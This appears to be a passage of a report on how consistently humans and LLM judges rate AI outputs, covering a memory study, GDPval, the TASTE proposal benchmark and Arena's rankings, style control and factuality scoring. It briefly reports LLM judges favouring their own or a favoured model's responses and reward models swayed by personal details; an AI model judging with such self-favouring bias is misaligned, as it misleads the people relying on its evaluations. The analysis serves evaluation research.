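The participants changed nearly a third of their choices within three days, even though they had no reason to prefer anyone else's taste to their own and the researchers had picked pairs whose answers differed substantially. Slight preferences seem to have been less stable than strong ones, as one would expect, but the samples are small, and the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11, so it could be chance. The researchers still dropped the slight preferences and used only the strong ones to train and test a reward model.

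Some of the 24 mismatches may not have been reversals, because a participant who said "slightly better" the first time and "about the same" the second also counts as a mismatch. The researchers do not say how often this happened. In the full dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If the repeats contained the same share and participants had been forced to choose, about half of those ties would have matched the original preference, raising repeatability to about 77%.

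Circumstances may also have changed. One question in the dataset asks when to work on a presentation due tomorrow afternoon, and the person who asked it may want a different kind of answer once the presentation is over.

This evidence gives a plausible range for how consistent the seven story readers were with themselves, but it doesn't measure their actual consistency. Pairs of readers disagreed on overall preference 48.1% of the time. Subtracting the rate at which a reader would disagree with themselves leaves the lasting disagreement.

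| If the story readers were as repeatable as | Repeatability | Disagreement from inconsistency | Lasting disagreement | Correlation between readers without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with slight preferences | 59% | 41 points | 7 points | 0.22 |
| All participants | 68% | 32 points | 16 points | 0.11 |
| People with strong preferences | 74% | 26 points | 22 points | 0.08 |

In all three rows, inconsistency accounts for more than half of the disagreement. This undermines the claim that the disagreement came from different weights rather than random errors. The first row may be the most realistic, because the stories were close in quality and readers with no preference still had to choose. That row is also barely above the 58% minimum implied by the readers' totals.

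The last column, which corrects for noise in the same way as for the wine competitions, supports the researchers on a different point. Two readers agreed 1.9 points more often than people tossing coins would, and a reader with a repeatability of 68% repeats 18 points more often than a coin would. Dividing 1.9 by 18 gives 0.11, far below the 0.68 for the wine judges, so the story readers' underlying opinions would have been almost unrelated. These estimates are rough, since the 1.9 could easily be off by a few points. But for noise to explain everything, readers would have to repeat their own choices no more often than they agreed with each other, and the uneven totals make that very unlikely.

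A direct test would cost only about $233. The seven readers would each judge 20 of the 60 pairs again a month later, with the sides swapped, at the original rate of $100 for 60 pairs. This would provide 140 repeat judgments, nearly twice as many as the memory study had.

### LLM judges that did not waver

The researchers also had an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, score the stories. This judge combined five set-ups of Llama and Qwen models. They chose it because its scores correlated at 0.64 with readers' average ratings in the older study. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on every attribute, and the researchers counted the story with the higher average as the judge's choice.

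It chose the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while the readers gave reasoning models 55.2% of their votes. It picked R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, though the readers leaned towards V3. All five set-ups favoured reasoning models, but three of them used the same Llama model, so the five results are not all independent.

R1 had a win rate of 98.3% over V3, even though its stories scored an average of only 0.21 points more. Turning scores into choices discards the size of the difference, so a judge with a small, steady bias picks the model it favours nearly every time. Human raters are less consistent, which pulls win rates towards 50%. A gap between 98% and 55% can therefore reflect differences in consistency as well as opinion.

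On overall preference for the DeepSeek pairs, the LLM judge matched the majority of student readers only 30% of the time. In one pair, all seven readers preferred V3's story, and some complained that R1's took too long to reach the premise, but the judge chose R1's. If the judge had detected real quality that tired students missed, the students should have favored the same stories, only less strongly.

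The judge tended to give higher scores to writing with shorter sentences, especially for engagement, where the correlation with sentence length was −0.70. This may explain part of its preference for GPT-5, but R1 and V3 write sentences of nearly equal length, so it must have preferred R1 for some other reason.

The memory study found a similar problem with a different judge. GPT-5.2 compared the answers in both orders and made the same choice 78% of the time, but those choices matched the participants' only 60% of the time. Across all pairs, it chose the personalised answer 67% of the time, compared with 45% for the participants.

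Skywork, a published reward model, was even more lopsided. It gave the personalised answer the higher score in 81% of pairs when its input included the participant's personal details, and in 20% when the researchers removed those details and left the answers unchanged. Its agreement with the participants was poor both times, at 53% and 59%.

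## Professionals grading work and research proposals: GDPval and TASTE

The story readers were students judging fiction. Professionals grading work in their own field might agree more, because they share training and standards. Two benchmarks provide evidence on this. GDPval covers everyday professional work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides, and TASTE covers AI safety research proposals.

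### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it includes up to five occupations that consist mainly of computer work and pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished product that the professional made in response. At least three reviewers checked every task. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, and these 220 take an expert about seven hours each.

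The graders were other professionals from the same occupation. They read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled products. The main results compare each model's product with the human expert's. Seven models attempted each task three times, and three professionals graded every attempt, which makes 13,860 comparisons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content alone, so the blinding was imperfect. Graders could have recognised OpenAI's models by their em dashes and Claude by its use of the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally gave its own name. If graders share a prejudice for or against AI, recognising AI work would make them agree more often for reasons unrelated to its quality.

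### Accuracy against presentation

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5 won outright in 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o in 12.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Graders had to explain their choices, and the researchers sorted the explanations by main reason. Claude excelled at presentation, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 excelled at accuracy, such as following instructions carefully and calculating correctly. When Claude lost to the human, it was most often because it had not followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. This resembles the trade-off between accuracy and clarity in the invented profiles, because nearly every client wants both correct figures and a readable document.

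Differences between tasks may also explain part of the pattern. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and GPT-5 did best on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the occupations that need plain text differ from those that need slides, so the file type may not be the cause. The researchers ran Claude through Anthropic's app to use its file-creation feature, and some of Claude's lead may come from the app.

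GPT-5's formatting problems came partly from its default behaviour. Black squares appeared in more than half of its PDFs. A longer prompt, with instructions to turn each page into an image and inspect it, removed them all and raised the model's win rate by five points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had glaring formatting errors, down from 86%.

A loss can also mean different things. Other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. They judged its product unfit for use in about 29% of their ratings, including roughly 3% in which they judged it harmful or dangerously wrong. They preferred it to the human's product in another 23%, and found it usable but weaker in the rest. The form described a vote for GPT-5 as disagreeing with the original grader, so the experts knew the earlier verdict and may have deferred to it.

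### What 71% agreement means

Two GDPval graders agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. Both figures include half marks. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's product is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Suppose that out of 100 pairs of verdicts, 66 are identical, 24 are opposed, and in the other 10 one grader calls a tie while the other picks a winner. Each of those 10 counts as half an agreement, so the agreement rate is 71%, although only 66% of the pairs are identical.

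The small five-point gap between the automated grader and the humans may be misleading, because the human product usually won and a grader could therefore score well without reading anything. The table uses the win rates of the four OpenAI models to show how often a grader who always chose the human's product would match a human grader. It counts ties as wins for the human.

| Model | Comparisons the model won | Match for a grader who always picks the human |
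|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 61.0% |
| Average | 29.0% | 71.0% |

On these four models, a grader who never opened a file would agree with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other across the benchmark. If a tenth of verdicts were ties, that grader's average agreement would fall to 66%, the same as the automated grader's.

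Correcting for chance makes the gap between the automated grader and the experts look much larger. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.42 between experts and 0.31 between the automated grader and an expert. For the four OpenAI models, though, two graders who picked at random but matched each model's win rate would agree about 60% of the time. Using 60% as chance agreement lowers the kappas to 0.27 and 0.14, so the automated grader's agreement with an expert exceeds chance by only about half as much as the experts' agreement with each other.

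Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less suitable because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie in the middle. But the weighted kappa that Hodgson used for medals handles ordered verdicts, and its measure of observed agreement is the half-mark formula. Patwardhan and colleagues report that agreement was highest for the weakest models, as expected when nearly every verdict goes the same way. The automated grader also matched experts less well on OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own writing.

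### Labelling research proposals

A good research proposal is harder to recognise than a good spreadsheet because nobody has done the research yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can pick the proposals that experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals, with four judges for each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

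This arrangement provides a useful check because each researcher can be compared with the two people in the other discussion pair, who had judged the same proposals without hearing that researcher's arguments. For proposals that answered the same question, agreement with these outsiders was as follows.

| Judgments | Agreement with outsiders |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
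| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Before discussion, the researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement rose only among judgments made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could easily be random variation because each figure is based on about 70 comparisons. The 83% figure is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

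For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer and included each proposal in at most ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, most of which compare proposals for different questions. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, and the top three together supplied 79.

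The paper's 77% figure for the researchers' own accuracy comes from comparing these answers with the outsiders' scores. Often no single outsider had scored both proposals, so the calculation takes one outsider's score for each and checks which is higher. If one outsider is strict and the other generous, the wrong proposal can look better, so Baig and colleagues think 77% is slightly too low. But they also justified the confidence and score filters by showing that the filters raised agreement in the same ratings, which tends to make the estimate too high. Seven pairs were dropped because the outsiders' scores tied. Different ways of limiting repeated proposals would have given estimates from 70% to 82%.

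A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. That is little time to form a considered opinion of a four-month project.

### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both had found the text confusing. More time or clearer writing could prevent these errors. In another 21%, the researchers gave different weights to a project's importance, its novelty and the chance of finishing it. In one case, a researcher favoured a simple plan to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces, while her partner thought the plan lacked novelty. They understood each other's views after discussing the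 plan but kept their rankings.

The largest category, at 23%, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Researchers who value the same things, read carefully and hold steady opinions can still disagree for this reason. Unlike a difference of taste, such a disagreement has a right answer that someone could find by doing the research. In a further 9%, one researcher did not know about relevant earlier work.

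This breakdown probably understates noise, because people discussing their scores give reasons for them and don't mention that they might have scored the proposal differently on another day. Neither GDPval nor TASTE reports how often graders would repeat a verdict when unknowingly shown the same work again. In addition, one of the models that the benchmark tests did the sorting.

When the facts are in dispute, results are a better standard than expert opinion. Baig and colleagues mention other tests of research judgment that use experimental results, citations or publication as the standard.

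### The ceiling that disagreement sets

When experts disagree with one another, no judge can agree with all of them. Suppose that one item in each pair really is better and that every expert identifies it with probability p, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If two experts agree 77% of the time, p is about 87%, so even a perfect judge would match any one expert only about 87% of the time. A typical fellow expert would match 77% of the time, so a model could score above that without the test being flawed.

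TASTE's 77% does not fit this formula, because it compares two unequal sides. The benchmark's answers come from confident researchers, while the outsiders' scores could have any level of confidence. If the answers are right with probability a and the outsiders with probability b, agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Many combinations give 77%:

| Benchmark answers that are right | Outsiders' choices that are right |
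|---|---|
| 77% | 100% |
| 87% | 87% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 100% | 77% |

A perfect judge's score would equal the value in the left-hand column. Confident answers with large gaps are probably more accurate than the outsiders' choices. If so, the ceiling is above 87%. The formula also doesn't fit GDPval's 71%, because ties receive half marks.

The calculation means something different if the experts make no errors but hold different standards. Suppose that in every pair, 87% of experts prefer one item and 13% prefer the other. Two experts still agree 77% of the time, and a judge who always sides with the majority still matches a random expert 87% of the time. But the other 13% are not mistaken, and a judge who knew each expert's standards could match every one of them.

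The ceiling also depends on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. If experts are unanimous on 54% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they agree 54 + 23 = 77% of the time. A judge that doesn't know which expert's verdict it must match will be right on half of the split pairs on average, so its best possible score against a random expert is also 77%. For such a judge, 77% agreement among experts therefore implies a ceiling between 77% and 87%.

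### How the models scored

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models on TASTE, at 60%. If label errors are independent, they cannot explain why it scored below the outside researchers, because such errors shrink every judge's lead over chance by the same factor. Fable 5's lead was 10 points and the outside researchers' was 27, so the model had a little over a third of their lead, however accurate the labels were.

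Even that advantage is uncertain. If 19 models each chose at random on all 92 pairs, the best would score at least 60% about half the time. Random choices would also give the 19 scores a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the actual figure is 5.1. This comparison is only approximate because the models' choices are correlated. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning also added 12 points in another test where it scored one proposal at a time.

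None of the nine models released after Fable 5 scored higher, and the newest of them, Claude Opus 5, got 51%. Seven of the 19 models scored below 50%, the level expected by chance. This may be bad luck. If it is not, these models' judgments reliably track something that matters to the researchers, but in the opposite direction.

The 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question are a likely example. When the models could see the question, 16 of the 19 scored below 50% on these pairs. They favored the proposal that answered the question more closely, although their instructions were to judge the idea itself. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models by 17 points on average.

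Models may also weight other attributes differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. Fable 5's importance ratings correlated at 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers' answers. Its novelty ratings correlated at 0.12 with its own preferences and 0.36 with the researchers' answers. The other four models showed the same pattern, so the models apparently could recognise the novelty that researchers rewarded but gave it little weight. A halo effect may inflate the link between importance and preference, since each model supplied both.

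Showing models some of the researchers' past ratings had mixed effects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked. Baig and colleagues considered this a flawed shortcut and left the examples out of the main test. But if researchers hold different standards, a model needs to know an individual's preferences to match that person's answers, and a higher score would show that it knew the ten researchers better rather than that it was better at judging research.

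### How many graders each item needs

A win rate near 50% can mean that two products are equally good or that graders cannot tell which is better. A side experiment for TASTE compared AI-written proposals with paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise.

If the problem is noise, adding graders and taking a majority vote will help. The gain depends on each grader's accuracy, which we can estimate from how often graders agree if we assume that they are equally accurate and make independent errors.

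| Agreement between two graders | One grader is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 68% | 72% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 77% | 87% | 95% | 98% |

Three graders are more than enough at 77% agreement. At 53%, the TASTE researchers' level before discussion, a majority vote would need about 27 graders to be right 90% of the time. Discussion and confidence filters take much less work than adding that many graders, but the filters work by discarding the hard pairs.

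When graders have different standards, adding more graders only measures the split more precisely. If 70% of qualified people would prefer product A, the margin of error with ten graders is about 28 points either way. Ten graders are enough to distinguish near-unanimity from an even split, but not a 70/30 split from an even one. This is consistent with Korn and Welty's finding that capturing the spread of opinion often takes more than ten ratings per item.

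GDPval uses three graders per product. Using ten would raise the number of comparisons from 13,860 to 46,200, each taking more than an hour. If the aim is to compare models' average performance, some of that time may be better spent on additional tasks, because errors by different graders largely cancel out over many tasks. Learning which tasks divide the profession requires more graders per product.

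### What written rubrics add and leave out

The researchers in TASTE graded with a detailed rubric, a written list of criteria. It defined a score of 5 as an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher and a score of 1 as a typical idea from a language model. It also listed faults to ignore, such as a poor choice of dataset that a team could easily change. Even with this rubric, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussion. None of them graded without it, so the study does not show how much less they would have agreed.

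The same rubric helped some of the models. It raised Fable 5 from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 40% to 55%, while Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained only a point or two. The models still rewarded answers that stuck closely to the question, even though the rubric warned against this.

The researchers may have agreed so little partly because the rubric left the weighting to them. It suggested averaging the quality of the research question and the quality of the method, but leaning towards whichever mattered more in that area of research. Fixed weights would have removed some of this disagreement, but they would also have replaced the researchers' views on what matters with those of whoever wrote the rubric. The coffee association's formula does something similar by giving every aspect the same weight.

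Narrow criteria can produce high agreement in the same way. Suppose a rubric for legal memos lists eight points to cover. Memo A covers all eight, while Memo B covers seven but warns of a serious risk that the rubric's author did not foresee. Lawyers using the rubric will all choose A, while lawyers without it may split evenly. The rubric then raises agreement from 50% to 100%, even though the client may be better off with B. Much of what GDPval's graders responded to, including structure, style and relevance to the client, is hard to list in advance.

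To reveal criteria missing from the rubric, graders can choose the better memo overall before filling in the rubric. If experienced lawyers keep preferring the memo with the lower rubric score, their written reasons will show what the rubric omits. Nearly all the lawyers will share some of these reasons, which belong in the rubric. They will disagree about others, and someone would have to decide whose standard to use before adding those.

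## Arena: one ranking from millions of different users

GDPval and TASTE had small groups of professionals judge work that the researchers chose. Anyone can vote on Arena, and voters bring their own tasks. The site began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

A user types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. They can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, calling a tie or marking both as bad. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast once the names are visible don't count towards the ranking. Arena then uses the votes to fit one Bradley-Terry strength per model.

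In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking with 1507 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, and every model in the top ten had at least 1492. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the leader would beat the runner-up in 50.3% of decisive votes and a model with 1492 points in about 52%. Voters choosing between the first and tenth models therefore divide almost evenly, but the ranking alone cannot show whether that is because they ask for different things, like different things or barely see a difference.

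### Different prompts, different rankings

Arena's prompts vary widely. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. They then took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had an LLM judge compare answers from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films.

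The same judge decided every comparison, so differences between voters cannot explain the pattern. But GPT-4 was ahead on every topic listed. A programmer and a film fan would have seen gaps of very different sizes between the models, but neither would have had much reason to prefer Llama.

Newer models are better examples of how rankings change with the prompt. Arena has a separate ranking for the hardest prompts from expert users. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, which uses data from December 2025, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 were nearly tied on general prompts, with 1465 and 1460 points. On expert prompts, Opus led Grok by 105 points, 1545 to 1440, which is enough to win about 65% of decisive votes.

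Among 139 models, those that reason before answering scored a median of 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while the others scored 9 points lower. GPT-4.5, which Karpathy thought would appeal to people with "high taste", scored 17 points lower on expert prompts. This is a weak test of his idea, because hard technical questions take different expertise from judging jokes and verse.

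Other categories hardly change the order at the top. In the September 2026 coding ranking, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 shared first place with 1552 points, and Fable 5, which ranked first overall, was third with 1551. A one-point gap is far too small to show that Fable 5 is worse at coding.

Arena's categories also have a weakness as a test of the task explanation, because people vote on answers to their own prompts. Expert prompts come from expert users, who may check answers more carefully or dislike chattiness more than others do. A change in the ranking between categories could therefore come from the tasks, the raters or both. To separate the two, Arena would have to ask ordinary users to rate answers to experts' prompts, and experts to rate answers to ordinary users' prompts.

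Even if the tasks account for the whole change, they explain little of the disagreement. When two models split the vote evenly, two random voters with separate prompts favour the same model 50% of the time. With a 65/35 split, they do so 54% of the time (0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35). So for Opus and Grok, a pair that LMArena picked because its ranking changed so much, limiting both voters to expert prompts raises agreement by only about four percentage points.

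Broad categories could hide larger differences between individual prompts. Prompt-to-Leaderboard (Frick et al., 2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and predict every model's Bradley-Terry strength for that prompt alone, so two coding questions can produce different rankings.

Arena has since built a product on the same principle. *Introducing Max* (2026) describes a router that sends each prompt to the model most likely to do well on it. A test version entered the ordinary blind votes under a codename and came first overall, with 1500 points, and in coding, mathematics and the other major categories. If one model had been the best choice for every prompt, the router could at most have equalled it. Unless the router's lead was luck, the best choice must therefore vary from prompt to prompt, even within a category such as coding. Because the router learned from votes, this variation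 may reflect style as well as ability.

### When two people judge the same prompt

Arena normally collects one vote on each pair of answers, from the user who wrote the prompt. Its ordinary data therefore cannot show how often two people would agree about the same pair.

Chiang and colleagues checked this in 2024 by giving past comparisons to two experts, both Berkeley graduate students. The experts did not know which model had written which answer, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, looking up facts online. They judged 160 comparisons of GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 2 13B and 160 of GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their agreement with the original users ranged from 73% to 83%, which Chiang and colleagues took as evidence that the votes were of decent quality.

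But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these comparisons, so raters would often have agreed by chance. The last two columns below correct for this using each rater's win rate for GPT-4 Turbo, though ties make them approximate.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Raters | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | User and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
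| Llama 2 13B | User and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Expert 1 and expert 2 | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | User and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | User and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |

The users and the experts agreed that GPT-4 Turbo was better, but agreed much less about which answers were exceptions. In the second row, they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Today's top models are much closer in quality than GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 13B were, so raters can no longer agree just by favouring an obvious winner.

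Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts mostly to prompts with no right answer, and the extra disagreement between experts and users mostly to factual errors that users missed. The second explanation is plausible, because only the experts were told to check facts. But users knew why they had asked, so a user who wanted a quick reminder of a command would not be mistaken to vote against the full tutorial an expert preferred. Nobody judged the same comparison twice, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement is noise and how much reflects lasting differences.

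LLM judges would be a cheap source of second opinions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. But Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose those responses.

### A ranking for each user

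Another approach is to fit a separate ranking for each voter, as Bradley did with the pork judges. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, did this for 115 Arena users with at least 25 votes each. The rank correlation between each user's ranking and the overall one averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after every vote, but only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry strengths. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

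These users each provided too little data to support that conclusion. The dataset covers 20 models, and these users wrote an average of 59 different prompts. At one vote per prompt, each model would appear in about six of a typical user's votes. A model that truly wins 60% of its comparisons would win three or fewer of those six about 46% of the time, so even users with identical tastes would end up with very different rankings.

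The large gap between 0.43 and 0.04 also suggests a problem with the method, because both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues think the Bradley-Terry method is more sensitive to individual taste than Elo. It is also more sensitive to sparse data. As with the food products, a model that never loses has no finite Bradley-Terry score relative to the others, and perfect records are common with only six votes per model. Elo ratings stay closer to their starting point because each vote moves them by a limited amount.

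Splitting each person's votes in half and fitting a ranking to each half would test whether the differences between people are real. They would be if each person's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled other people's. The differences could still come from the tasks people brought, because one user mostly asked about history and government while others asked about a wide range of topics. Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their ranking, reducing the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry strengths. But they tested this on only 18 users, and they chose the prediction model's design by its performance on those same users.

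Voters' standards also change over time. Chen and colleagues followed individual voters in Arena's log and compared votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes that marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among the same voters, so newcomers alone cannot explain it. But among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat. Asking which answer is better seems to have protected the ranking from rising expectations. The stable average doesn't show that individual voters are consistent, since their changes of mind could cancel out.

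### Taking style out of the score

By 2024, some results on Arena looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked very high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. In August 2024 they introduced style control, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

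log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + c₁ × (length difference) + c₂ × (difference in headings) + …

The other style features are bold text and lists. Li and colleagues measure length in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and scale the difference by the total:

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

An extra 20 tokens therefore matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The calculation estimates the model strengths and the style coefficients together. Roughly, the length coefficient depends on whether each model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, across many comparisons between the same two models.

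Suppose that model A always writes 600 tokens, model B always writes 200, and each wins half the time. The length difference, as a share of the total, is 400/800 = 0.5. If the length coefficient estimated from votes involving other models is also 0.5, A's extra length adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to its log-odds of winning. Since the two models tie, B's strength must be 0.25 higher, or 43 points on Arena's scale. B would rank first after the adjustment, with a predicted win rate of 56% if both models wrote answers of the same length.

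The adjustment dropped GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok 2 mini below most leading models and substantially raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length mattered far more than any kind of formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* introduces a later version that also adjusts for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds.

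Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can remove some of the effect of substance along with the effect of style. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is more likely to be right. The formula may then attribute wins to length when they were due to the reasoning, and lower the model's score for being thorough. The researchers suggest randomised experiments, which could present the same content at different lengths.

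Style control also uses one coefficient for everyone, so it subtracts the average preference but not the differences between people, such as those among the PRISM participants. If half of voters liked long answers and the other half disliked them equally, the coefficient would be zero and the adjustment would do nothing, even if length decided most of the votes.

### Is style part of quality?

Whether to remove the effect of style depends on what the ranking is for. Headings and plain sentences matter to someone choosing a chatbot to explain medical letters to patients, because they affect what patients understand, but they may not matter to someone choosing a model to feed answers into another program. The Berkeley team's adjustment is useful to both, as long as they can also see the original ranking.

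In *Factuality in the Arena* (2026), Arena argues that rewarding style is fine because good communication is essential in chat. It worries that an attractive answer will hide factual errors, so it measures the errors directly. Software extracts checkable claims from both answers, and AI agents search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, by a margin that depends on the gap between the averages. Arena then fits a single set of model strengths to both the human votes and these results. Factuality gets 25% of the weight by default, but Arena also plotted how scores change as the weight goes from 0% to 100%.

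This applies the weighted sum from the start of the report to real data. As factuality gets more weight, OpenAI's and xAI's models rise or keep their rank, while Anthropic's and Google's fall or keep theirs. Human preference and factuality were only weakly positively correlated across models. A buyer who cares more about factual accuracy could reasonably choose a different model from a buyer who goes by the votes. In 2025, GDPval's graders found a similar contrast between GPT-5's accuracy and Claude's presentation, using different models and tasks.

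The factuality score doesn't measure how useful an answer's claims are. An answer that makes no factual claims scores the same as a truthful one and higher than a false one. A model could therefore score well by avoiding factual claims, which is why Arena keeps human votes in the formula. The score also doesn't cover opinions, fiction or faulty reasoning from true facts.

### Describing models as a panel describes coffee

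To explain why voters disagree, researchers need a fuller description of how models differ than length and factual accuracy provide, much like the one descriptive analysis gives for food. Human panels would be slow, so two projects use language models to describe the differences.

VibeCheck, which Dunlap and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, looks for a vocabulary to describe how models differ. A language model reads pairs of answers and proposes traits that might separate the two models, such as friendliness or formality. A panel of LLM judges then decides which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. The system favours traits that the judges apply consistently, that distinguish the models and that help to predict users' votes. Coffee panels also drop words with no agreed meaning, but they don't choose words because they predict what people like.

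In conversations comparing Llama 3 70B with GPT-4, VibeCheck described Llama as friendlier, funnier and somewhat more controversial. These traits identified which model wrote an answer 80% of the time, but predicted which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time. The models had recognisable styles, but users differed in how they responded to them.

Some of that shortfall is unavoidable. If Arena users repeated their choices 68% of the time, like the participants in the memory study, even a perfect predictor could match at most about 80% of their votes. The rest could come from accuracy and other aspects of content that the traits don't capture, or from users who weight the same traits differently. Fitting separate weights for each user would help distinguish these explanations, but would require many more votes per person.

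Feedback Forensics, a 2025 toolkit by Findeis and colleagues, measures personality traits across many models and which traits human feedback rewards. It relies on automatic annotators. As with any descriptive panel, one way to test their scores is to check whether two annotators agree.

If two language models agreed closely on the trait scores, the scores would be unlikely to be mostly noise. But the models may share conventions that people do not, just as trained cuppers may with a word such as "malic". To check this, writers could deliberately make answers warmer or more formal in known steps, and these answers would serve as reference samples like the coffee panel's. The annotators' scores should rise with each step, and human readers should notice the same change.

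### How fragile is first place?

Arena's ranking influences which models people try, so small changes at the top matter to developers. Chen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who found that removing a few votes can change which model ranks first.

In the September ranking, Fable 5 led Opus 4.6 by two points. Fable 5 had 27,189 votes, so removing one of its wins against an equally strong model would lower its score by about 0.013 points. Removing around 160 such wins, or 0.6% of its votes, would erase the lead. If two models were only a few hundredths of a point apart, removing two or three such wins would be enough.

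The result is less serious than it sounds, because Arena's own margins of error already left first place undecided. Fable 5's score had a margin of 5 points either way, and Opus 4.6's had a margin of 4. Since November 2025, Arena has also published each model's "rank spread", the range from the best to the worst position that the margins allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above its own. Removing the most influential votes is still a useful test, because it can reveal that a lead depends on a few odd prompts or suspicious users.

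*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) also criticizes Arena for letting developers test unreleased models under codenames and publish only the one that does best. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest score would be too high, because scores vary by chance and the developer picks the luckiest version. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

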